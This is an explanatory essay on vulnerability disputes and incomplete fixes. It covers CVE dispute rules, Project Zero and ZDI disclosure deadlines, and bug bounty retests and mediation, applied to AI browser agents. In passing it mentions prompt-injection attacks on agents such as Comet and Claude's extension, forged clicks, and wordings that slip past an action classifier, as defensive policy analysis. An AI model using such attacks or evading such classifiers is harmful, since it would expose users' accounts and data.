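MITRE has no product to defend. Besides being a Top-Level Root, it runs a CNA of Last Resort, which assigns identifiers when no other CNA covers the product or when someone has successfully disputed a CNA's refusal. MITRE warns that disputed refusals get no extra resources. They join the queue with every other request, and staff assess "to the extent practical" whether there is reasonable evidence of a flaw, which is far less than rerunning the attack in a laboratory.

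### The steps of a dispute

The first version of the dispute policy, which the CVE Program (2022) adopted in September of that year, set out these steps:

1. The person disputing a record sends the CNA a written argument, with evidence such as engineering findings.
2. The CNA acknowledges it within three business days.
3. The CNA consults the people involved and decides within another five business days. It can take longer if it tells them so, but once an extension passes 15 business days, the dispute may go to the Root.
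4. If the CNA agrees, it changes the record. If it refuses, or the change is unsatisfactory, the person can appeal to the Root and then to the Top-Level Root, which follow the same steps.
5. The Council of Roots may then take the case. Its decision is final, and if it declines, the Top-Level Root's decision stands.

If all four levels met the basic deadlines, the whole thing would take 32 business days, or a little over six weeks.

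When a dispute has merit but the CNA won't change the record, the CNA of Last Resort adds a "disputed" tag with an explanation. The record stays in the catalog.

Version 2.0 replaced this policy on July 2, 2025. The CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2025) acknowledged complaints that the old process was a "black box" and promised clearer guidelines and streamlined procedures. The program also added three terms to its glossary: Adjudicator, Escalation and CVE Record Dispute. The announcement doesn't mention any new deadlines or a change in who makes the final decision. An adjudicator in this program rules on a CVE record, not on whether a fix works.

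### Two disputes under the revised policy

The curl project's first dispute as a CNA shows how slow the revised process can be. A researcher had reported a bug in how curl checks that a website's security certificate matches the site's name. The developers fixed it on December 8, 2025, and added tests to keep it from coming back, but decided that it didn't deserve a CVE record. An attacker could exploit it only if the user's program connected to a hostname that begins with a dot, which the internet's ordinary naming system doesn't allow, and if several other unlikely conditions were met.

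The researcher appealed to MITRE, and the dispute reached curl on February 10, 2026. The developers explained their decision and linked to the public discussion. MITRE asked for their reasons again on May 28 and June 15. On June 24, after 134 days, it ruled that the bug would not get an identifier. It called itself "the adjudicating authority" and said its decision was final.

Curl's case was strong, at least as the project tells it, and MITRE probably decided correctly. But MITRE only summarized curl's reasoning and agreed with it, without describing any test or analysis of its own, so a researcher who lost this way would learn very little about why. During the 134 days, the two sides were arguing about whether the old bug had been a vulnerability, not about the repair, since both could see that curl had changed the code.

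Another dispute had the opposite outcome. The CVE Board (2026) discussed it on January 7, in minutes that call the two sides CNA1 and CNA2. CNA1, the vendor, didn't at first consider the reported behavior a vulnerability. CNA2 sided with the researcher and complained to MITRE, which put the two in touch. CNA1 asked for more time to work with the researcher and the maintainer of an open-source project. In the end, CNA2 published the record itself.

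So a vendor's first refusal isn't final. The minutes don't include an explanation of what changed. They also omit the names, so outsiders can't look up the record and judge the result. Board members agreed that clearer explanations of such decisions would prevent misunderstandings.

One misunderstanding concerned the 72-hour limit for assigning an identifier, which finders often cite. According to the minutes, the period is meant to start when someone determines that a vulnerability exists, not when the finder reports it. A vendor that is still deciding whether a vulnerability exists can therefore take much longer than three days without missing the deadline.

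### Ray and the "disputed" tag

A dispute can also end without either side prevailing. CVE-2023-48022 is a record for Ray, a framework for running AI programs across many computers. It describes how a remote attacker can run code on a Ray server by submitting a job. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed the record. It argued that Ray is meant to run submitted code, and that the company tells users in its documentation to keep Ray inside a controlled network. Attackers nevertheless exploited servers that users had left open to the internet.

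Anyscale was right that Ray was working as designed, but attackers still got in. A security team that took "disputed" to mean "probably false" could have left its servers exposed. Perplexity and SquareX had a similar argument about Comet's hidden interface.

JFrog's *Vulnerability or Not a Vulnerability?* (2026) describes another such case, CVE-2023-42282, in which a small JavaScript library called ip could mistake a private internet address for a public one. A researcher obtained a CVE record that rated the bug critical. The maintainer called its security impact "rather dubious", arguing that programs would rarely pass the library an address an attacker had chosen. He later archived the project. Other developers replied with examples of real software the bug would expose.

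The maintainer surely knew the library better than anyone, but that was less of an advantage in a dispute about how other people used it. The same applies to agents, since Perplexity knows what Comet's code does but may not know which accounts a customer is still logged into when asking for a summary of a Reddit page.

The program requires an explanation with every "disputed" tag, and anyone in the program who displays the record must show both. At the CVE Board's October meeting, some participants suggested that a group with several perspectives should settle permanently disputed records (CVE Board, 2025). Others preferred to present both positions and let users decide based on their own circumstances.

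The second view makes good sense for Ray. The same server could be reasonably safe on a closed network and open to attack on the internet, so two users could read the same record and rightly come to different decisions. The view works much less well for a disputed fix. Whether version 1.0.80 of Claude's extension rejected forged clicks doesn't depend on the user's circumstances, and presenting both companies' positions would leave the user to find out which was right.

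### Why so few records are disputed

Tod Beardsley, a member of the CVE Board, counted the disputes in runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026). He went through the catalog's change history in January 2026 and sorted the records by the year in their identifiers:

| Year | Records | Still marked disputed | Rejected after a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 31,103 | 126 | 17 |
| 2024 | 38,912 | 105 | 82 |
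| 2025 | 40,480 | 120 | 18 |

The last two columns add up to between three and five disputed records per thousand. Most disputed records are not rejected. The program had rejected 13 percent of the 138 for 2025 and 44 percent of those for 2024, a year Beardsley calls an outlier without explaining why.

He suggests that most records may be basically fine, or that disputing one may be so much trouble that people don't bother unless they are really annoyed.

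The first reading is partly true because vendors publish many of the records about their own products and have little reason to dispute what they wrote. This would keep the number of disputes low even if finders were unhappy.

There is also a fair amount of evidence for the second. In January 2023, Plugin Vulnerabilities (2023), a company that had disputed a record, reported no progress after three weeks and no answer when it asked what happens if a CNA refuses to respond. A report described by SecurityBrief US found that maintainers often fix a questionable bug because that is less work than disputing it. A contributor to a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2025) complained that disputes "have no nuance" and often "stay perpetually open". Curl's 134 days came after the revision that was supposed to help. Even the Board agreed in January 2026 that running disputes through email threads between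 organizations was inefficient and made cases hard to follow.

Neither these complaints and anecdotes nor Beardsley's count can show how many people gave up. The count covers records that carry the tag or that the program rejected after a dispute. If a CNA refuses to create a record and wins, as curl did, the catalog has no record to count. A dispute that ends with a quiet correction may also leave no tag. MITRE says, without giving figures, that disputes over published records are more common than disputes over whether to create one, which suggests that the disputes with no record to count are the smaller group.

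The most important disputes about agents are probably among those missing from the count. A finder who thinks a repair failed is usually asking the vendor to admit it, and the vendor's refusal doesn't produce a record. The low count is therefore poor evidence that vendors and finders mostly agree about fixes.

CNAs published 15,176 records in the first quarter of 2026, up 19 percent from the previous quarter. Reservations of new identifiers rose 39 percent, which the program attributes to AI-driven discovery of vulnerabilities. This growing workload will make it hard for the program to investigate individual disputes more deeply than it does now.

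### Who pays for the rulings

The program's authority depends on organizations choosing to take part, and its operation depends heavily on the American government. In the spring of 2025, a problem with the government's contract put the program's funding in doubt. The CVE Foundation's *Ensuring the Longevity of the CVE Program* (2025) called this a "funding snafu" and argued that money was only part of the uncertainty about the program's future. CNAs responded to the threat by reserving an unusually large number of identifiers that quarter.

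CISA still sponsors the program. At the January 2026 meeting, a Board member again asked to see MITRE's contract with the agency. The program's administrative office, which MITRE runs, again said it could not provide the contract. So at least one of the people overseeing the program doesn't know the terms under which MITRE, its main operator, works.

This limits how much anyone can rely on a ruling, though it doesn't make any particular ruling wrong. The program's main sanction against a CNA that breaks the rules is to revoke its status, which is a deterrent only while that status is worth having. A disputed agent may also need several rulings over a year or more as the vendor changes it, so users need a body that will still exist to make the later ones.

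The CVE Board, whose members include employees of Microsoft, Cisco and other large vendors, has also discussed its own independence. Under one proposal in its minutes, a small group of members without conflicts of interest would review complaints. Participants generally agreed that Roots could help gather the facts while others made the decision. An adjudicator for agent repairs would need a similar separation, since the people best able to test an agent often work for a competitor.

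### What the rules mean for agents

Under rule 4.2.3 of the CVE rules that took effect on August 25, 2026, a CNA can't decide whether to issue a record based solely on the type of technology, such as AI or cloud hosting. A vendor therefore can't turn a finder away just because the product is a language model on its own servers. CVELogic's *openai CVE Vulnerabilities & CVE List (2)* includes a record for a hosted agent, CVE-2025-7021, which covers a flaw in OpenAI's Operator that let an attacker imitate the browser's controls and capture passwords.

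Where software is hosted can still affect who decides. OpenAI (2025) describes itself as the CNA for its "products and services", but the CVE Program's May 2026 newsletter limits OpenAI's scope to installed software, such as desktop and mobile apps. CNAs may not assign identifiers outside their scope. If the newsletter is right, a flaw that exists only on OpenAI's servers would go to another CNA or to MITRE, which would make the first decision instead of OpenAI.

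Under Rule 4.1.1, if a vendor determines that a vulnerability exists, other CNAs should agree. No matching rule covers a vendor's denial. This difference is sensible, because a company rarely has a commercial reason to invent a flaw in its own product. Perplexity's rating of Zenity's calendar attack as critical should have been enough for any CNA to agree that a vulnerability existed, but its description of SquareX's work as "entirely false" would not have had the same weight.

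If a flaw is already public, rule 4.2.1.2 requires a Root to decide whether a vulnerability exists when the CNA with the closest scope declines to assign an identifier or doesn't respond within 72 hours. This helps when a vendor is silent, but may help less when the vendor replies promptly to say it is still investigating. If the flaw isn't public yet, a finder who receives a denial has to use the dispute process.

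CNAs should also normally count a default setting as a vulnerability if it leads to surprising or poorly documented security behavior, but not a well-documented change that the user made. SquareX's demonstration would be hard to count under this standard because it relied on someone turning on developer mode. Manifold's would be harder to dismiss because its forged click could start a task in the default mode, even if the user still had to approve it.

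The rules help finders least with prompt injection. Rule 4.1.6 usually excludes ways around an imperfect detection technique, and Anthropic's action classifier looks like such a technique. If a finder discovers a wording that gets past it once in 500 tries, Anthropic could reasonably decline to create a record. That makes sense for a catalog, which would otherwise need a new identifier for every rewording of an attack. Zenity's second route around Comet's file block would have a better chance of getting a record, because the rule makes an exception for specific mistakes in how the vendor built the technique.

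According to the Board's October 2025 minutes, the program's AI working group has drafted a playbook on when prompt injections and other AI flaws should get identifiers. The group thought most such problems arise in the applications built around models rather than in the models themselves. Under the existing rules, a CNA that can't decide should lean toward assigning an identifier, so that people at least have a name for the problem.

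The program is also preparing to let AI companies assign identifiers to flaws they find in other organizations' products, through its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*. The pilot leaves the ordinary rules in force, so the vendor would keep its right of first refusal. Even so, a company that sells an agent could end up assigning the identifier for a flaw in a competitor's agent.

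### Where a repair enters the record

A CNA assigns an identifier to a vulnerability, not to its fix, and should do so whether or not a fix exists. The fix appears mainly as a detail of the record. The record should name the fixed versions of the product, and the CNA should update it when a fix becomes available, but neither is required.

A finder can challenge a claimed fix through a dispute, since anyone may dispute the content of a CVE record, including the fixed version. Garware found that PraisonAI's advisory history had named the wrong release as fixed. If a CVE record contained the same error, Garware could dispute it, and a Root could settle the question by inspecting two packages.

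When a fix is incomplete, rule 4.2.8 lets a CNA either treat the remaining weakness as a new vulnerability with its own identifier or keep using the old one. Suppose Anthropic created a record for ClaudeBleed. It could list version 1.0.72 as fixed, because by then an attacker's extension apparently could no longer give Claude its own instructions, and open a second record for the forged clicks. Or it could keep a single record and list no fixed version. A user who looked up only the first record would see the flaw as fixed in one case and open in the other, even though the software was the same.

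The rules mention three statuses for a product: "affected", "unaffected" and "unknown". There is no obvious place for "partly fixed". A CNA can explain the details in the description, and the rules encourage it to explain how related identifiers and fixes fit together. But the rules don't require it to state who retested the product, how many attempts they made or whether they tried variants.

The record for a product that exists only as a hosted service carries an "exclusively-hosted-service" tag. The rules allow dates as well as version numbers, so a record for a hosted agent could state that the agent was affected until August 13. A finder who saw the attack work on August 20 could then dispute the date, with a recording as evidence. The vendor would answer with its own logs, and the Root would have to choose between the recording and the logs, because both versions of the agent might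 no longer be running by then.

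## Project Zero and the Zero Day Initiative: deadlines after an incomplete fix

A finder who disputes a CVE record may wait months for a ruling, and the vendor can leave the product unchanged the whole time. A publication deadline gives the finder more leverage, because the finder can publish when it passes without anyone's agreement. Google's Project Zero and the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) have used deadlines for more than ten years, and both have had to decide what happens to the deadline when a vendor's fix doesn't work.

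Project Zero and the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) are both rival finders. Project Zero is a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software. Schoen (2022) counted 376 reports that it made under its standard deadline between 2019 and 2021, including 96 to Microsoft, 85 to Apple and 60 to Google itself. ZDI belongs to Trend Micro, which sells security products. Platforms such as HackerOne work for vendors, but ZDI buys flaws from researchers and then reports them to the vendor, as TechTarget explains. A vendor therefore can't end the matter by closing a report in its own bounty program.

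### Terms when the fix works

Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a vendor has 90 days from the report to release a patch. If it meets that deadline, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing technical details, so that users have time to install the patch. For example, if the vendor releases a patch on day 47, Project Zero publishes the details on day 77. If there is no patch by day 90, Project Zero publishes anyway, though it may allow 14 more days if the vendor can deliver a patch in that time. When attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets seven days instead of 90.

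The Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy* allows 120 days, after which ZDI publishes a limited advisory that tells users how to protect themselves. The deadline used to be about 180 days. *Are Vulnerability Disclosure Deadlines Justified?* (McQueen, Wright and Wellman, 2011) found strong evidence that even this longer deadline sped up patches, but some indirect evidence that 45 or 60 days might be impractical.

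Google's researchers had let vendors choose the date for more than a decade. Project Zero (2019) explains in its FAQ, last updated in July 2025, that many fixes took over six months and some never came. Of the 1,927 reports it counted from February 2015 onward, vendors patched 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 in the grace period. Vendors therefore usually release something on time, but these figures don't measure how many of those patches later proved incomplete.

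Since July 2025, Project Zero has also published an early notice about a week after reporting a flaw. The notice gives the vendor's name, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Willis (2025) explained that the main aim was to alert companies that build on other companies' software, since a flaw is fixed for users only when they install the update. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* shows that the practice continued into 2026, and that each report eventually moves to a table of those marked "Fixed", "Working as Intended" or "Won't Fix". A similar public entry from early November would have put a date on SquareX's claim that it had sent Perplexity a report, though it would not have proved that the report was usable.

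If a vendor refuses to fix a flaw, Project Zero ends the embargo and publishes the report, marked "WontFix", with its own assessment of the vendor's reasons. It doesn't have to persuade the vendor first, and outsiders can examine the evidence for themselves.

### Terms when the fix fails

Until 2020, Project Zero had no consistent rule for incomplete fixes. A researcher could file the remaining weakness as a new flaw or add it to the old report. From January 2020, according to Security Magazine's *Google announces Project Zero's full 90 day disclosure policy*, the team would tell the vendor about an incomplete fix, add the details to the existing report and set no new deadline. Willis (2021) repeated the rule for "variants" of flaws that Project Zero had already reported. The current policy page and list of questions neither repeat nor withdraw the rule. It is probably still in force, but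 a vendor reading only those pages wouldn't learn about it.

ZDI chose to set a new, shorter deadline. In 2022 it announced three periods for flaws that result from a failed patch, which Duo's *Zero Day Initiative Changes Disclosure Policy For Faulty Patches* lists:

- 30 days for critical flaws that ZDI expects attackers to exploit.
- 60 days for critical and high-severity flaws where the patch offers some protection.
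- 90 days for the rest, where it expects no imminent attacks.

ZDI's current policy still treats incomplete or faulty patches separately from other flaws.

If a vendor patches a vulnerability on day 47 and somebody finds a way around the patch on day 100, Project Zero would add the bypass to a report that has been public since day 77. Attackers could then read about it before the vendor has a second patch. ZDI would give the vendor at least another month to fix the bypass before publishing it.

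Project Zero's rule gives vendors a strong reason to get the first patch right, but the users harmed by a failed patch had no part in writing the rule. ZDI's rule protects those users from copycat attacks, but they may keep believing for up to 90 days that the first patch worked. Neither finder has to choose between these harms, because each could announce immediately that a fix had failed and withhold the details. Project Zero already handles new flaws this way in its early notices.

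### Microsoft's printing flaw

In 2020 Microsoft and Project Zero disagreed about when to disclose that Microsoft's fix for a Windows flaw was incomplete. The flaw, CVE-2020-0986, was in a program that helps older applications print. An attacker who already controlled a restricted program on the computer could use the flaw to gain wider access, and attackers did so that spring.

- June 9, 2020: Microsoft releases a patch.
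- September 24: Maddie Stone of Project Zero reports that the flaw is still exploitable. Microsoft gives what remains a new identifier, CVE-2020-17008.
- December 23: the 90 days end, and Project Zero publishes the details with a demonstration.
- January 12, 2021: Microsoft releases a second patch.

The printing program had let the attacker choose the memory addresses it copied data to. Microsoft's first patch replaced the addresses with offsets (distances from a starting point), but the attacker could choose those too. The patch stopped the original attack without fixing the root cause.

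Project Zero's rule against new deadlines for incomplete fixes covers only flaws that Project Zero reported. Others had reported this one, so Project Zero gave Microsoft a full 90 days. A vendor could therefore get no extra time or three extra months for the same incomplete fix, depending on who reported the original flaw.

Microsoft had planned to release the second patch in November, but testing revealed problems. The next realistic release date was January 12, six days after the 14-day grace period would have ended. Project Zero therefore published while Microsoft was still working on the patch, and anyone could study the demonstration for 20 days before Microsoft released the patch.

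Microsoft objected in 2015 when Google published a flaw two days before a scheduled patch. Chris Betz, then a senior manager at Microsoft's security response center, argued that Google was putting a fixed date ahead of customers' safety. Microsoft releases most patches on one Tuesday a month so that companies can plan for them, and it has to test each one on a wide range of computers. This argument is stronger for an incomplete fix, because a rushed second patch might also fail. Project Zero introduced the grace period in February 2015, partly in response to cases like Microsoft's.

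By December, more than six months had passed since Microsoft released a patch that was supposed to stop a known attack. I think Microsoft had a fair case for the extra six days but a weak one for keeping the flaw secret any longer. Both companies accepted that the first patch had failed, because anyone with an updated copy of Windows could check the demonstration. They disagreed only about when to disclose the flaw.

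### What an incomplete fix cost SharePoint's users

Deadlines did not prevent a much worse failure in 2025 involving SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organization. Many customers run SharePoint on their own servers.

- May 16: a researcher from Viettel Cyber Security breaks into SharePoint at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest run by ZDI, which passes the flaws to Microsoft.
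- July 8: Microsoft releases patches.
- July 14: the security company Code White announces that it has reproduced the attack.
- July 18: Eye Security, a Dutch company, detects a wave of break-ins.
- July 19: Microsoft warns customers and acknowledges that its July update had only partly addressed the flaws.
- July 20 and 21: it releases emergency patches, with two new CVE identifiers for the bypasses.

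Microsoft took 53 days to produce the first patches, less than half of what ZDI allows, so the deadline probably didn't rush it. After those patches failed, even ZDI's shortest deadline would have been far too long, because attackers needed only ten days. Microsoft then produced the second patches within about three days of the wave of attacks. That suggests how fast a vendor can move in an emergency, though Microsoft may have started work on them earlier.

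Eye Security soon counted more than 400 compromised systems, and the victims included the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. Some intruders stole cryptographic keys that would let them back in after a server was patched, so owners had to replace the keys too. Some of the servers had probably never received the July 8 patches, so the count is an upper estimate of the compromises caused by the incomplete fix. Microsoft also traced the first attempts to July 7, the day before those patches, so at least one attacker may not have needed them to find the flaw.

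### The PHP leak

The programming language PHP runs on the servers behind about 70 percent of websites. In October 2026 its developers had to fix two critical flaws that could let a stranger take over one of these servers, and they lost control of the embargo just before it was due to end.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) recounts that one of the developers had noticed the first signs of the more serious flaw in 2024. Nobody knew how to turn it into an attack, every proposed repair had drawbacks, and the security team, which decided by consensus, couldn't agree on one. Work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation, which funds much of PHP's development, called the delay "a structural failure".

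That changed on August 11, 2026, when the security firm Calif reported a working attack with the same root cause. OpenAI independently reported the root cause that day, and the security company Wiz sent more ways to attack it on August 24. The repair became the Foundation's top priority. It involved about 200 files and more than 10,000 lines of new code, according to *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026).

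The developers aimed to release the patch on October 22. On October 20, someone posted the two CVE identifiers on Hacker News, a discussion forum unrelated to the news site that examined Claude's extension. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the post named PHP and said the flaws allowed server takeover. The developers moved the release up a day. Shortly after they announced it, Calif mistakenly published a video of its demonstration.

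Chainguard, a company that distributes secured software, had received the patch in confidence. On the morning of October 21, it published software containing the fix, more than six hours before the agreed time. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, justified this by saying that attackers were already exploiting the flaws. According to *PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026), the PHP Foundation objected that it had found no working public exploit. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) concluded that the evidence didn't support the reports of exploitation.

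Amazon had recorded an exploitation attempt four days before the patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). That makes Lorenc's worry look more reasonable, but an attempt can fail, and attackers can use an exploit without making it public. PHP's developers had reserved the right to release early if they saw signs of exploitation, but they had no agreed way to decide whether the signs were strong enough, so Chainguard decided for itself.

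The October patches also proved incomplete. On November 19 PHP fixed 17 more flaws, one of which got around the October repair through damaged session files, which PHP uses to keep track of a website's visitors. Bar (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell and Critical PHP RCE Vulnerabilities* that the security company depthfirst had found this flaw and that Wiz, Bar's employer, had seen no attacks using it. PHP's developers had missed it despite ten weeks of work and help from several outside teams, and a shorter embargo would have given them less time to find it.

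### How long a secret can last

Project Zero has long argued that publishing an unfixed flaw gives attackers little help, because turning a report into a reliable attack takes a lot of skilled work. AI models weaken that argument, and in the PHP case they also weakened the argument that silence keeps users safe. Lorenc told The Register that after a researcher mentioned that a PHP flaw was coming, Chainguard's team used a leading AI model to find the same flaws that night.

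The PHP embargo nevertheless lasted about ten weeks, with no public evidence of a successful attack during that time. But Wiz had reported the problem 13 days after Calif did, and an attacker with a similar model could have found it without telling anyone. More participants also create more chances for a leak, which is why Project Zero usually declines to share its reports beyond the vendor. PHP's developers could hardly avoid sharing more widely, because other organizations package PHP for most of its users. Space Rogue (2026) complained in *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn't Security Research. It's Marketing Bullshit* that another security company had broken a different embargo by about six hours in November.

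The period after a patch is probably more dangerous than the period before it. A patch shows attackers which code the developers changed, and Project Zero warned well before current models existed that attackers study patches to work out the flaw. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that mass activity began shortly after the PHP patch was released. Withholding details for another 30 days still slows less capable attackers, but Willis acknowledged in 2021 that it would also make it harder for defenders to test patches and find variants.

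AI laboratories have had to choose their own disclosure terms for the flaws their models find in other companies' software. Google's AI flaw-finder, Big Sleep, follows Project Zero's terms, including the early notice. OpenAI's policy, introduced in June 2025, set no fixed deadline by default. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it would publish details of flaws found by its model Claude Mythos Preview no later than 135 days (90 plus 45) after reporting them.

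OpenAI's approach is easier on small projects. PHP's security team has worked through more than 100 invalid, duplicate or unreproducible reports since July, and a strict deadline on every valid report could push it into careless fixes. But the same team left its most serious flaw unresolved for well over a year when no outsider had set a deadline. A deadline that can be extended for a vendor that shows its progress seems better than none. After a patch has failed, I would set the deadline in days for any flaw attackers are likely to exploit, as they did in SharePoint.

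### What carries over to hosted agents

Project Zero's extra 30 days give users time to install a patch, so they are unnecessary when an agent runs entirely on the vendor's servers. In that case, a finder could publish soon after a retest confirms the fix. But browser agents such as Comet also put code on the user's computer, and people with old copies still need time to update.

Publishing the attack text could still put other people at risk. Several companies' agents share the weakness Brave found in Comet, so a text that no longer works on one might work on another. The finder can reduce that risk by publishing the date and result of the retest first and the attack text later.

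Hosting also makes a short deadline for a failed fix more reasonable. Within about a day, Perplexity disabled the interface that SquareX had attacked. A vendor can often contain a flaw this quickly by switching off the affected feature, even if a proper repair takes months. No deadline will produce a complete repair for prompt injection, so it makes more sense to give the vendor a few days to either contain the damage or tell users that the attack still works.

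Brave did something close to this in its note about Comet, but the note had no date or deadline, so Perplexity's users couldn't tell how old the warning was or when they would hear more. An entry like those in Project Zero's public list would have included both.

If a model change undoes the fix after the finder has published the full details, attackers already have the text of the attack, and an embargo can no longer protect anyone. The finder would have to tell the vendor and the public at the same time, and the vendor would have to repair the agent while the attack was public.

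## Bug bounty programs: retests, closed reports and mediation

Project Zero and ZDI can publish when their own deadlines pass, but finders who report through a bug bounty platform usually can't, because they have accepted the platform's and the vendor's terms. In return, they get a dated record of the report, somewhere to complain, and possibly a bounty. Anthropic takes reports through HackerOne, and OpenAI and Perplexity have used Bugcrowd.

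### What the closing labels mean

An analyst from HackerOne or the vendor first checks that a reported flaw is real and within the program's scope. HackerOne's *Post-Submission Guide* estimates two to four business days for this, and another four to ten days for the vendor to confirm the impact. The report then stays "Triaged", meaning everyone should treat the flaw as live, until the vendor has a fix. It may then go through a retest before it closes.

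| Label | Meaning | Does it say the flaw is fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The vendor has fixed a valid flaw | Yes |
| Duplicate | Someone reported the flaw earlier, or the vendor already knew | Not by itself |
| Informative (Bugcrowd: Informational) | The report is valid, but the vendor won't act on it | No |
| Not applicable | The report shows no real flaw in this product | No |

Neither platform has a separate label for accepted risk, so vendors use the third label. Bugcrowd's *Assigning Submission Statuses*, written for vendors, lists that label among the accepted reports, while its *Understanding Substates*, written for finders, lists it among the rejected ones but still describes the report as valid.

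"Duplicate" is the hardest label for a finder to check. The flaw may still be open under someone else's report, and HackerOne no longer lets outside researchers join the original report. Anthropic told both LayerX and Forever Security that their reports were duplicates. When a vendor says it already knew about a flaw from its own records, Bugcrowd requires it to supply evidence, while HackerOne only encourages it to identify the earlier report or explain how it discovered the flaw.

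Bugcrowd also forbids vendors to close a report as a duplicate of one already resolved. It reasons that if the attack still works, someone has bypassed the fix, so the new report counts as unique and can earn a reward. This is a good rule for incomplete fixes because the vendor can't use its own closed ticket to dismiss a bypass.

### Paid retests

On HackerOne, the vendor decides whether to request a retest and invites the original finder to do it. The vendor pays at least $50 for the retest from its bounty budget, and HackerOne usually suggests between $50 and $500. The finder states whether the flaw can still be reproduced and briefly describes the test.

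If the finder says the attack still works and the vendor agrees, the finder gets paid and the report goes back to "Triaged". If the vendor rejects the result, it has to explain why. The report still returns to "Triaged", according to HackerOne's *Retesting*, so rejecting the result doesn't by itself make the flaw "Resolved". But a vendor can close a report without a retest.

Fifty dollars is reasonable pay for repeating a demonstration, but not for spending a day looking for variants. A bypass counts as a new report and may earn a full bounty, so finders have an incentive to keep the retest narrow and do the more useful work of looking for variants separately.

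Vendors pay extra for Bugcrowd's standard retest, which one of Bugcrowd's own engineers carries out. The result changes the report's label automatically, so vendors can't reject the result as they can on HackerOne. But the engineer checks only the original flaw, and Bugcrowd's *Retesting* explicitly excludes bypasses and variations. Perplexity's January block on local files would have passed such a retest, because only a variant of Zenity's attack got through.

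Bugcrowd is trying a better form of retesting with some of its programs. According to Bugcrowd's *Retesting Submissions*, finders retest the fix and answer a separate question about whether they found a workaround or a related flaw. The results go to the vendor.

None of these procedures publishes the result automatically. A retest is part of the report, which starts out private. If the vendor later agrees to publish, it can choose a limited version that hides all comments and attachments, as HackerOne's *Disclosure* explains. The public might then see that a flaw was resolved without learning how anyone tested the fix.

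HackerOne also tells finders not to retest without the vendor's approval. That rule makes sense for a live service, where a test might expose other people's data, but less sense for a browser extension on the finder's own computer. Much of the best evidence in the browser disputes came from finders who kept testing after the vendor had announced a fix or closed the report.

Anonymous finders can't do paid retests. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that only three allowed anonymity, including Anthropic's HackerOne form. Someone who reports a flaw to Anthropic anonymously through that form therefore gives up HackerOne's only formal way to confirm the fix.

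### What mediators can decide

A finder who objects to a closing label on HackerOne can request mediation if the report closed less than three months ago and the finder has a positive "signal", a score that reflects whether their past reports were valid. According to HackerOne's *Hacker Mediation*, the platform then emails the vendor and asks it to try to settle the matter within three business days. If that doesn't work, HackerOne reviews the report and decides how far to press the vendor.

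The mediators have worked as security analysts, so they should be able to follow a technical argument. They can recommend a different outcome. HackerOne's *Navigating Hacker Mediations* says they may also bring in the platform's own analysts to correct a report if the vendor pays for that service. Neither document gives them the power to make a vendor change its product.

HackerOne can also pay a finder from its own "Make It Right" fund. HackerOne's *(Best) Practice Makes Perfect* describes one case in which the company corrected a report's status, apologized to the finder and paid $1,500. Such a payment compensates the finder but doesn't protect users if the flaw is still there.

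Bugcrowd lets a finder ask for a decision to be reconsidered, but allows only two requests of any kind per report, according to *Request a Response*. Some finders can also appeal once, to a different, senior engineer. The form in *Making an Appeal on a Submission* lists four specific grounds (scope, priority, duplicate and reward amount), so a finder who thinks a fix has failed would have to choose "Other".

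Intigriti is one of two smaller platforms that put more pressure on vendors. It bars mediators who have a conflict of interest, such as former employees of the vendor. If Intigriti sides with the finder and the vendor won't pay, it pays up to €1,000 itself, and it may suspend a vendor that loses more than five such cases in a year. But its *Mediation and compensation process* is mostly about money. When a vendor refuses to fix a flaw, Intigriti may challenge the decision but won't recommend a reward.

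Finders use Immunefi to report flaws in projects that often hold large sums. Its mediation recommendations don't bind the vendor, but Immunefi's *Mediation* says that if the vendor disregards one, the finder may publish without restriction, "assuming the bug is fixed". That condition protects users when the dispute is about payment. It is much less helpful when the dispute is about whether the bug is fixed, because a finder who says the repair failed has, by their own account, no right to publish.

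All these mediators work for companies that depend on vendors' business. HackerOne said in 2022 that it charged most vendors a subscription and had largely phased out its 20 percent commission on bounties. Katie Moussouris, HackerOne's former chief policy officer, said that calling the process mediation was "kind of misleading" because a platform was unlikely to overrule its customers. She runs a company that advises on bounty programs, so she has a commercial interest too.

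### How well triage works

HackerOne's figures suggest that Moussouris was too pessimistic. The company said it had ruled for finders in 74 percent of valid mediation requests in 2021, and in the same share in 2022 up to that point. But TechTarget's *Researchers criticize HackerOne over triage, mediation woes*, which reported these figures, also quoted Tommy DeVoss, one of the platform's highest earners, as saying that mediation "almost never solves anything".

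Both could be right, because HackerOne counted only the requests it considered valid. Suppose finders made 300 requests, HackerOne accepted 100 as valid, and 74 of those succeeded. HackerOne would report a success rate of 74 percent, although only about a quarter of all requests would have succeeded. HackerOne also defined success as an outcome that met industry standards, such as paying the promised bounty. It didn't say how many cases, if any, concerned a failed repair.

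Vendors have some grounds to argue that most challenged closures are correct, since a challenge takes a finder little effort and may earn them money. HackerOne's figure suggests otherwise for the requests it accepted, but the figure is four years old and can't settle the question unless we also know how many requests HackerOne turned away.

The finders in TechTarget's article mostly complained about delay. One said a vendor silently fixed a flaw but did not reply to the report for ten months. These anecdotes come from people unhappy enough to talk to a reporter, and others declined to be quoted because they had good experiences. HackerOne admitted its mediators were slow and said it had hired more.

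Both finders and HackerOne now use AI. HackerOne asks finders not to paste long descriptions of possible harm from ChatGPT into mediation requests. It doesn't say how many people do this, so it's unclear how much of the workload such text accounts for. In a guide to its triage service, HackerOne (2025) said its own AI, Hai, would be able to make and justify many of the decisions to close invalid and duplicate reports. Its help center now has pages on AI-assisted validation and duplicate detection.

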